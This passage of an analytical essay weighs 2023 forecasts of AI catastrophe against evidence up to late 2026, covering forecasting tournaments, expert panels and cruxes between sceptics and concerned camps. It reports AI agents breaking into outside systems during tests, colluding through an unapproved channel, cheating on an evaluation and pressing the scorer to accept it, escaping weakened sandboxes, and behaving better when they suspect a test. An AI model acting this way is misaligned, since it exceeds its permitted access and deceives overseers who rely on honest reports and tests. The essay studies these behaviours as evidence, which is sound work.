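Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average squared error is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25.

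How much these results should raise our trust in the experts' view of AI depends on how independent the four results were. If they were fully independent, the probability of all four together would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', a likelihood ratio of roughly 65. But the same advances in language models drove all four. If they amount to one surprise, the ratio is the experts' average probability of 24.6% divided by the superforecasters' 9.7%, or about 2.5. The true ratio is probably much nearer to 2.5.

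The experts' advantage also disappeared outside AI. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate over the resolved questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts forecast that clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. People who work on a technology may expect more of it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the technology does well.

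AI experts did worse in other contests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, organised in 2021 and 2022. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress both times, and experts underestimated it even more. In those years, it was common for both people who worried about AI and people who didn't to underestimate how fast it would progress.

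The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the short-run questions and found correlations close to zero between accuracy and long-term risk estimates of every kind, including extinction. Knowing who had the better record would therefore not have helped a reader in 2023 choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and one continuing the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

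### What the expert panel expected in 2025 and 2026

The 339 experts on the institute's later panel include highly cited AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, so it depends less on people who were already worried about extinction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported its first results in November 2025. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Most experts forecast much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did.

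Even so, the experts seem to have underestimated AI a little. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them again how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel also forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

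A few weeks later the panel turned to harm. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's credence that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity:

| By | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the figure for rapid progress is below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without any condition. This suggests that the earlier figure depended partly on who took part. It doesn't show that experts became less worried, because the two groups contain different people.

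The median expert also gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and members of the public 35%, which fits poorly with the idea that the public panicked while specialists stayed calm, at least for harm on this scale. The panel also foresaw benefits. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports its forecast that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy.

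### Ten claims from 2023

Choosing claims after the event can make either side look wise, so the ten claims below had to meet three conditions: a prominent person or body made the claim publicly in 2023; it concerned capabilities, hacking, human control, biology or persuasion; and evidence from before December 2026 bears on it. These conditions exclude claims about extinction itself and Hinton's guess in May 2023 that AI would surpass people in 5 to 20 years, a period that begins only in 2028. They still leave room for choice, so the results are not a hit rate for either side. The labels "alarmed" and "sceptical" apply to the claims rather than to the people who made them.

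| Claim | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: within two or three years AI could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Alarmed | Borne out |
| Bill Gates: GPT technology may have reached a plateau | Sceptical | Not borne out |
| British government: by 2025 AI would make cyberattacks faster, more effective and larger | Alarmed | Undecided |
| British government: AI was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025 | Sceptical | Borne out |
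| Pause letter: not even developers can reliably control their most powerful AI | Alarmed | Borne out |
| Marc Andreessen: AI is "controlled by people" | Sceptical | Not borne out |
| Amodei: within two or three years there was a substantial risk of AI enabling many more people to carry out large biological attacks | Alarmed | Undecided |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google: AI fakes on social media would make the 2024 elections "a mess" | Alarmed | Not borne out |
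| Sam Altman: AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it did so at general intelligence | Alarmed | Borne out for text |
| Simon, Altay and Mercier: fears about AI and misinformation were overblown | Sceptical | Borne out so far |

Forecasts about capabilities are the easiest to judge. A system with a gold-medal performance in mathematics and high marks in dozens of academic subjects can keep up with an educated person for an hour. Gates admitted that he might be wrong about the plateau, and he had signed the May statement on extinction, so a person could doubt that progress would be fast and still worry about where it would lead. Official estimates have also lagged behind progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity task AI could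 complete was doubling every eight months. By February the institute had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that pace too.

The British government made its two claims about hacking in a paper published shortly before the Bletchley summit. The second held, but only narrowly. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small company network, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. Eight months later, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.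 Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, so the result measures what the models can do rather than what criminals have done with them. The evidence on actual crime is thinner. Losses that Americans reported to the FBI from cyber-enabled crime roughly doubled, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, but the total doesn't measure how much of the increase AI caused. The government's first claim therefore remains undecided.

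The pause letter's complaint about control looks less rhetorical now than it did in 2023. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated through an unapproved channel. They had also found a way to cheat on the evaluation, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats.

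Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed the fourth, which dated from January. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation but had accidentally left them connected to the internet. It judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real. The incidents count against Andreessen's phrase as a general reassurance, because the agents did things their developers had neither asked for nor noticed at the time, although a defender of his could say that people set up the tests and made the mistakes.

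Amodei gave his warning about biological risk to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, and the best test of it so far came two years later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

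This counts against the warning but doesn't refute it. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a later analysis estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Amodei's warning covered the period up to July 2026, by which time the models were considerably stronger. He had also spoken of a substantial risk, which can be real even if no attack follows.

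Schmidt's election warning failed more clearly. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined known uses of AI in that year's elections and found that half were not meant to deceive. People could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. There was plenty of falsehood in the 2024 elections, but little of it depended on AI.

Altman's prediction, seemingly about the same danger, did much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI and people argue for political positions in online chats. AI shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. In a separate experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations for charity. Its advantage seems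 to come from writing more, since it wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

But people in these experiments had agreed to hear the argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Altman was right about AI's ability to persuade, and Simon, Altay and Mercier have so far been right that fears about its political effects went beyond the evidence. An election campaign that gets millions of voters into long conversations with AI could still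 change that.

### How far these results bear on extinction

Correct claims about AI capabilities and misuse support the extinction claim only to the extent that the two are linked. The forecasters' answers give some idea of how strong they thought the link was. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even with that assumption, the superforecasters' median was below the experts' original 2%. Better AI scores on mathematics tests don't address the arguments made by teams that gave low figures, which included that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them.

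The 2026 panel's figures can be used in the same way. Suppose somebody accepts the median expert's estimates of a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and, for simplicity, ignores anything in between. If she thinks rapid progress is 25% likely, her credence in a catastrophe is 4%. If the results of 2026 persuade her that it is 75% likely, her credence doubles to 8%. The new evidence changes her credence only by changing her estimate of the speed of progress.

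The intrusions, by contrast, bear on the link itself. They are evidence that capable systems might act against their developers' wishes, an idea that used to rest mostly on argument, though the cases so far are milder than those the warnings described. The agents were mainly trying to succeed in their tests, and nothing suggests that they were seeking power over people. Suppose such incidents were 90% likely by now if AI is heading for a catastrophe, and 60% likely if developers will learn to prevent them. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the civil servant with a credence of 10% should raise it to about 14%. Someone who had thought such incidents nearly impossible without a deeper danger should raise their credence much more.

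A forecast can come true and still have been unjustified, as when someone expects rain because they dreamed of it and it then rains. If 64 people each answer six yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all six right.

Failed forecasts also have to be judged by the evidence available at the time. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal in mathematics. The first results of Steinhardt's contest, which came out in the summer of 2022, showed AI far ahead of what forecasters had expected in mathematics, and participants in the tournament still had three months to raise their figures. This makes it harder to defend the 2.3% as a reasonable reading of slow progress that ended unexpectedly.

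## Finding evidence that would separate overshoot from undershoot

No AI catastrophe has happened since the 2023 surge in concern. The sooner people expected a catastrophe, the more each year without one suggests that they worried too much.

### How much survival so far is worth

Suppose a woman in mid-2023 had a 5% credence in an AI catastrophe by 2100 and spread the risk evenly over the remaining years. She would have given a 99.8% chance of no catastrophe by December 2026, while someone who saw no risk would have given 100%. Because these predictions are almost the same, the absence of a catastrophe so far does little to show which view is right. Her credence for the rest of the century should now be about 4.8%, and it has dropped only because less of the century is left.

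A claim that the risk is 20% a year fits the evidence less well, because it implies only a 46% chance of getting through the same period. Someone who initially thought the two claims equally likely should now favour the milder one by more than two to one. So quiet years are evidence against predictions of disaster soon, but barely count against predictions of disaster at some point this century. The early years are even weaker evidence against warnings about systems that nobody had built yet. Quiet years will be stronger evidence once AI far more capable than people has been running for a while.

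Extinction adds a further difficulty because observers can only see histories they survived. If 1,000 worlds each faced a 20% yearly risk of extinction, about 460 would reach December 2026, and everyone in them would have seen no such disaster. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens survival as evidence of low risk. John Leslie pointed out that a prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. The problem is much smaller for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, because most people would survive to observe it.

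### Choosing what to look for

An observation is more useful if it is much more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Suppose, for illustration, that a finding has a 90% chance of turning up if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 30% chance if it isn't. These figures show how the finding would change the beliefs of two people who accept them.

| Credence beforehand | After seeing the finding | After looking and not seeing it |
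|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 43% | 3% |

Seeing the finding triples the odds of catastrophe, while not seeing it divides them by seven. The absence is stronger evidence because a dangerous world would nearly always produce the finding. Anyone trying to show that the 2023 surge overshot should therefore check for the absence of things that ought to have appeared by now if the danger were real. A finding that is 90% likely in a dangerous world and 80% likely in a safe one, such as a chatbot making a sinister remark, would raise the second person's estimate only from 20% to 22%.

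The second person's odds are about 25 times the first person's before the search, and they remain 25 times as high whichever way the search turns out. Evidence that both people read the same way can eventually push both close to certainty, but the person at 1% would need five separate findings of this strength just to pass 50%.

They would converge faster if they could find a crux, an open question whose answer would move their estimates by a large amount.

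### Two camps look for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in April and May 2023, while the surge was under way. As Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters from its 2022 tournament. The institute found most of the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. It picked people who disagreed strongly, so neither group represents experts in general.

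Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. Both sides learned to do this well, but their forecasts changed very little. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median in the concerned group fell from 25% to 20%.

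Part of that fall was a response to the surge itself, not to the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of them and about an hour on each of four. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was to happen, nearly always by 2030, and what their credence in catastrophe would be if it did.

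The most promising crux was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. The table gives one pair's answers, under the aliases the institute assigned them.

| | Credence in catastrophe now | Chance of a "yes" | Credence after "yes" | Credence after "no" |
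|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

A "yes" would widen the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 30.3, and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to this crux, the best one for this pair, should remove about 5% of their disagreement on average, leaving a gap of about 21.5 points. They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, and a plain weighted average of the two gaps gives 21.7. Several cruxes together might remove more, but nobody asked the participants how they would respond to combinations.

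Most of the expected narrowing comes from a "no". The median concerned participant would then drop from 25% to 22.8%, because years would have passed without an ability she expected to see. The median sceptic would rise from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", but gave that answer only a 1% chance.

Apart from a question about economic growth that runs to 2070, the most informative question for each camp was whether people on its own side would change their minds. Sceptics would change their estimates most if superforecasters put extinction at 5% or more, and the concerned group would do so if well-known alignment researchers (who study how to make AI act as people intend) halved theirs. The median sceptic wouldn't respond at all to the alignment researchers halving their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think people probably treat a change of mind among trusted peers as a sign of new information.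 That is reasonable for one person, but if everyone in a camp waits for the others, the camp's opinion can stay the same long after the evidence has changed.

The camps were closer on other matters. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in wellbeing. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of the apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous was therefore about timing, and a few years of evidence can't settle a difference of four centuries.

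### Better questions than the popular ones

A companion project tested whether interviews with experts could produce more informative questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named earlier events that would change it and said by how much. The answers form a tree of conditional forecasts, with extinction at the end.

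The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters to rate them. The rating measures how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction an answer would remove on average, where 100% would mean learning for certain whether extinction will happen. It accounts for how likely an event is, so a horrifying event that almost certainly won't happen scores low. Real questions also score low, even when an answer could change someone's estimate a lot. If someone puts the chance of extinction at 25%, and sees a 20% chance of news that would lower her estimate to 6% and an 80% chance of news that would raise it to 30%, the question scores only about 5%.

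The superforecasters gave their highest rating, 6.3%, to the question of whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response. They gave 3.6% to the second-highest, whether AI systems would take basic powers away from many people by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. The researchers also rated ten AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two public websites. The highest scored 0.28%, and a well-known bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test scored 0.27%. Among questions ending in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

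With only eight raters, the exact ranking isn't very reliable. The expert sample also leaned towards worry, since 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10%. But both projects suggest that the news people follow most closely, such as new abilities and economic growth, does little to settle the argument about catastrophe. Anyone can now forecast extinction and four of the most informative indicators on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

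### Which cruxes had resolved by December 2026

The next table lists seven of the 2023 cruxes. Each pair shows the concerned group's median first, then the sceptics'. For comparison, the unconditional credence in catastrophe was about 25% in the concerned group and about 0.1% among the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Credence in catastrophe if it happens | Position in December 2026 |
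|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | Apparently met |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.2% | Arguable |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | Open |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | Open |
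| The median superforecaster puts extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | Open until a survey in 2030 |
| AI causes two major disasters, the second much larger | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% | Open |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | Open |

The question covers several mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's AI helped to prove in November 2026. It requires only that prompts to an AI produced the key pieces of a solution, so it looks met, though a panel would have to confirm that. Based on their earlier answers, the sceptics should barely change their views and the concerned group should become slightly less worried, so for these 22 people the celebrated proof is very weak evidence about catastrophe.

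The question about disabling an AI is harder to judge. It counts hacking on the system's own initiative as power-seeking, and the break-ins of 2026 arguably qualify. But the developers had set up hacking tests, and stopping a test is not clearly the same as disabling a system because it sought power. The break-ins don't settle the METR question either, since a model can hack into a website without being able to copy itself and survive attempts to shut it down. Paul Christiano is one of the five alignment researchers, and his 2026 remarks about a meaningful near-term risk of losing control don't suggest that he has halved his estimate.

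A tally of resolved cruxes is biased at this stage. A question about whether an event will happen by the end of 2030 can resolve "yes" in 2026, but it can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Since most of these events are alarming, the early results will tend to favour people who were alarmed. One remedy is to compare the tally with the number of events the forecasts implied by now. If ten alarming events each had a 30% chance of happening between mid-2023 and the end of 2030, spread evenly, we should expect one or two of them by now, so seeing one would be no reason for anybody to become more worried.

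The conditional forecasts are also unstable. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the question about two AI disasters, their median probability of catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37%. When participants spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%. Some may have realised that disasters on that scale would frighten governments into acting. If so, what a warning sign implies about risk depends heavily on how people expect governments to respond.

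### The sceptics' own warning signs

Some critics of the May 2023 statement said in advance what would make them take extinction more seriously. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, accepted that a superintelligent AI could in principle wipe out humanity but considered this very unlikely. It argued that people would pass several "checkpoints" before extinction, each giving them time to step in.

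They started from the ways one species drives another to extinction, which are competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI can't yet do any of these by itself, because people supply its electricity, chips and buildings. An AI that understood this would want to keep people alive, much as people need the plants that make oxygen. The danger would become realistic only with developments such as these:

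- Machines run the whole economy that AI depends on, from mining and shipping to chip factories and power stations.
- Governments build autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction or biological warfare.
- AI's energy use and infrastructure expand greatly, which people would have to allow because "data centers do not build themselves".

The first checkpoint is still far off. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on a Mercedes-Benz production line with 96% success, but that was a trial of one job in one industry. On weapons, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments agreed in November to start drafting international rules, after 13 years of discussion. People have reached the third checkpoint and are mostly choosing to build data centres.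 *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports a forecast that data centres will double their electricity use by 2030, with AI accounting for most of the increase.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) replied in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.) The argument, as they set it out, is that a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints and people can intervene at each, so people can prevent the catastrophe. They divided the checkpoints into those before a superintelligence exists and those after.

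They thought the later checkpoints offered little protection. A system better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could earn money on financial markets, talk people into helping it, break into military networks and store copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. A checkpoint before anyone builds such a system is more promising, but it works only if developers recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and all agree to stop. New abilities often appear unexpectedly, and competition rewards developers who play down the risk. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for.

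The first half of this reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. An AI could be better than people at nearly every mental task and still not have a chip factory, and Richards and colleagues could fairly ask how long an AI that had deceived its human workers would still need them. The second half is stronger, because people who are able to intervene may not do so. The failed pause is only modest evidence of that, though, since a company that saw no danger in 2023 might still stop if it saw one later.

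The checkpoints are a poor test of the surge so far, because nobody on either side expected a fully automated economy by 2026. Its absence is about equally likely whether AI is dangerous or safe. That absence will become useful evidence only if the economy comes close to full automation while people still disagree about the risk.

### When models suspect a test

Tests of whether AI systems behave as their developers intend bear more directly on the danger, and some recent results look reassuring. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, reports that training OpenAI's o3 model to consult rules against deception before acting cut its rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, from 13% to 0.4%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with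 stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic weakened the barriers around its models. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

These large improvements may partly reflect models recognising that they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues also found that models often recognised this, and that they took fewer covert actions when they did. Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases an early version considered whether it might be in an alignment test.

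A hypothetical example shows how much test awareness can weaken the evidence from a passed test. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time, and a dangerous model that doesn't treat the situation as a possible test passes 30% of the time. An observer who puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10% should lower that estimate to about 3% when it passes. Now suppose the dangerous model treats the situation as a possible test in 96% of cases and behaves like a safe model in those cases. It then passes 92% of the time, and the observer should lower the estimate only to 9.8%, so a pass is almost no evidence of safety.

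This is the worst case. A model that mentions a test may behave no differently because of it, and better training may explain much of the improvement in Mythos 5.2. But researchers can't separate these explanations using the results unless they can measure or remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested, which is getting harder. The AI Security Institute found that recent models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Someone reading that reasoning couldn't distinguish a model that left out its suspicion from one that had none.

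A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. In Anthropic's 2026 break-ins, the models may have taken risks that they would have avoided if nobody had told them they were in a simulation. So alarming results from obviously artificial tests also deserve caution. Records of ordinary use, and tests that models demonstrably can't tell from ordinary use, are better evidence either way. If capable models behaved well in those for several years, that would be a good reason to think the concern of 2023 was too high.

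### Questions that nobody can settle in time

Forecasters can't be rewarded in 2100 for having been right about extinction, so researchers have looked for other ways to reward careful answers. One, used in the 2022 tournament, is reciprocal scoring, which rewards each group of forecasters for accurately predicting another group's forecasts. If each group expects the other to weigh the evidence carefully, its best strategy is to do the same.

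Reciprocal scoring works badly when everyone knows the conventional answer. Suppose a researcher has private evidence for 12%, but knows that the other group has read the surveys and will say 5%. She gets a perfect score by answering 5% and a worse one by answering 12%, so she answers 5% and her evidence never reaches anyone. The method can reward effort and discourage wild guesses, but it can't detect an error that both groups share.

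*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) introduced the "surprisingly popular" method, which is meant to find knowledge that only a minority has. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

If 100 people are asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, perhaps 60 will say yes. Those 60 expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 40 know that the capital is Canberra, but they know the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say yes. On average, the 100 people predict that 18% will say no. Since 40% do, the method picks "no" and corrects the majority's mistake.

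A survey could ask AI researchers in the same way whether the risk of extinction by 2100 is above 5%. But the method relies on a minority who know the answer and understand why others get it wrong, and perhaps nobody has that kind of knowledge about extinction. An answer could also be surprisingly popular because people had hidden their views rather than because they knew more. If 45% of researchers privately thought the risk was above 5% but had kept quiet, their colleagues might predict that only 30% thought so.

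Another response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares AI risk to a die whose faces are partly hidden. One face certainly has a star, and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and quoting a single figure would hide how little anyone knows. On this approach, a person overshoots only if her credence is above the range that the evidence allows. That is fairer to people who had to judge in 2023, but if the range is wide enough, almost nobody's credence would count as a mistake.

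### Observations and what they point to

The final table uses a 5% credence in catastrophe by 2100, the AI researchers' median in 2023, as a trial figure. It compares this figure with one of the four baselines, the credence that the evidence supports, but includes evidence from after 2023. "Overshoot" means an observation is a reason to go below 5%, "undershoot" means it is a reason to go above 5%, and "tracking" means it is roughly what someone at 5% should have expected.

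| Observation | Points to | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Already seen by December 2026** | | |
| No catastrophe since mid-2023 | Tracking | Almost none, except against claims of high yearly risk |
| AI helps to prove a famous theorem | Tracking | Very little for catastrophe |
| AI agents break into outside systems during tests | Undershoot | Modest, since they were trying to succeed at tests |
| AI reasoning becomes harder to monitor | Undershoot | Modest, since it mainly makes danger harder to detect |
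| New models break out of weakened barriers far less often | Overshoot | Small while models suspect they are in a test |
| Novices with AI do no better at laboratory biology | Overshoot | Small, and only for misuse of 2025 models |
| **Possible by about 2030** | | |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown | Undershoot | Large for sceptics |
| Evaluators look hard for those abilities and don't find them | Overshoot | Modest |
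| AI causes a disaster and then a much larger one | Undershoot | Large, unless governments respond well |
| Alarming events happen about as often as forecasters expected | Tracking | Modest |
| Capable models behave well for years in tests they can't recognise | Overshoot | Large |
| Experts who disagreed about the danger accept a method for keeping advanced AI under control | Overshoot | Large if it also works in practice |
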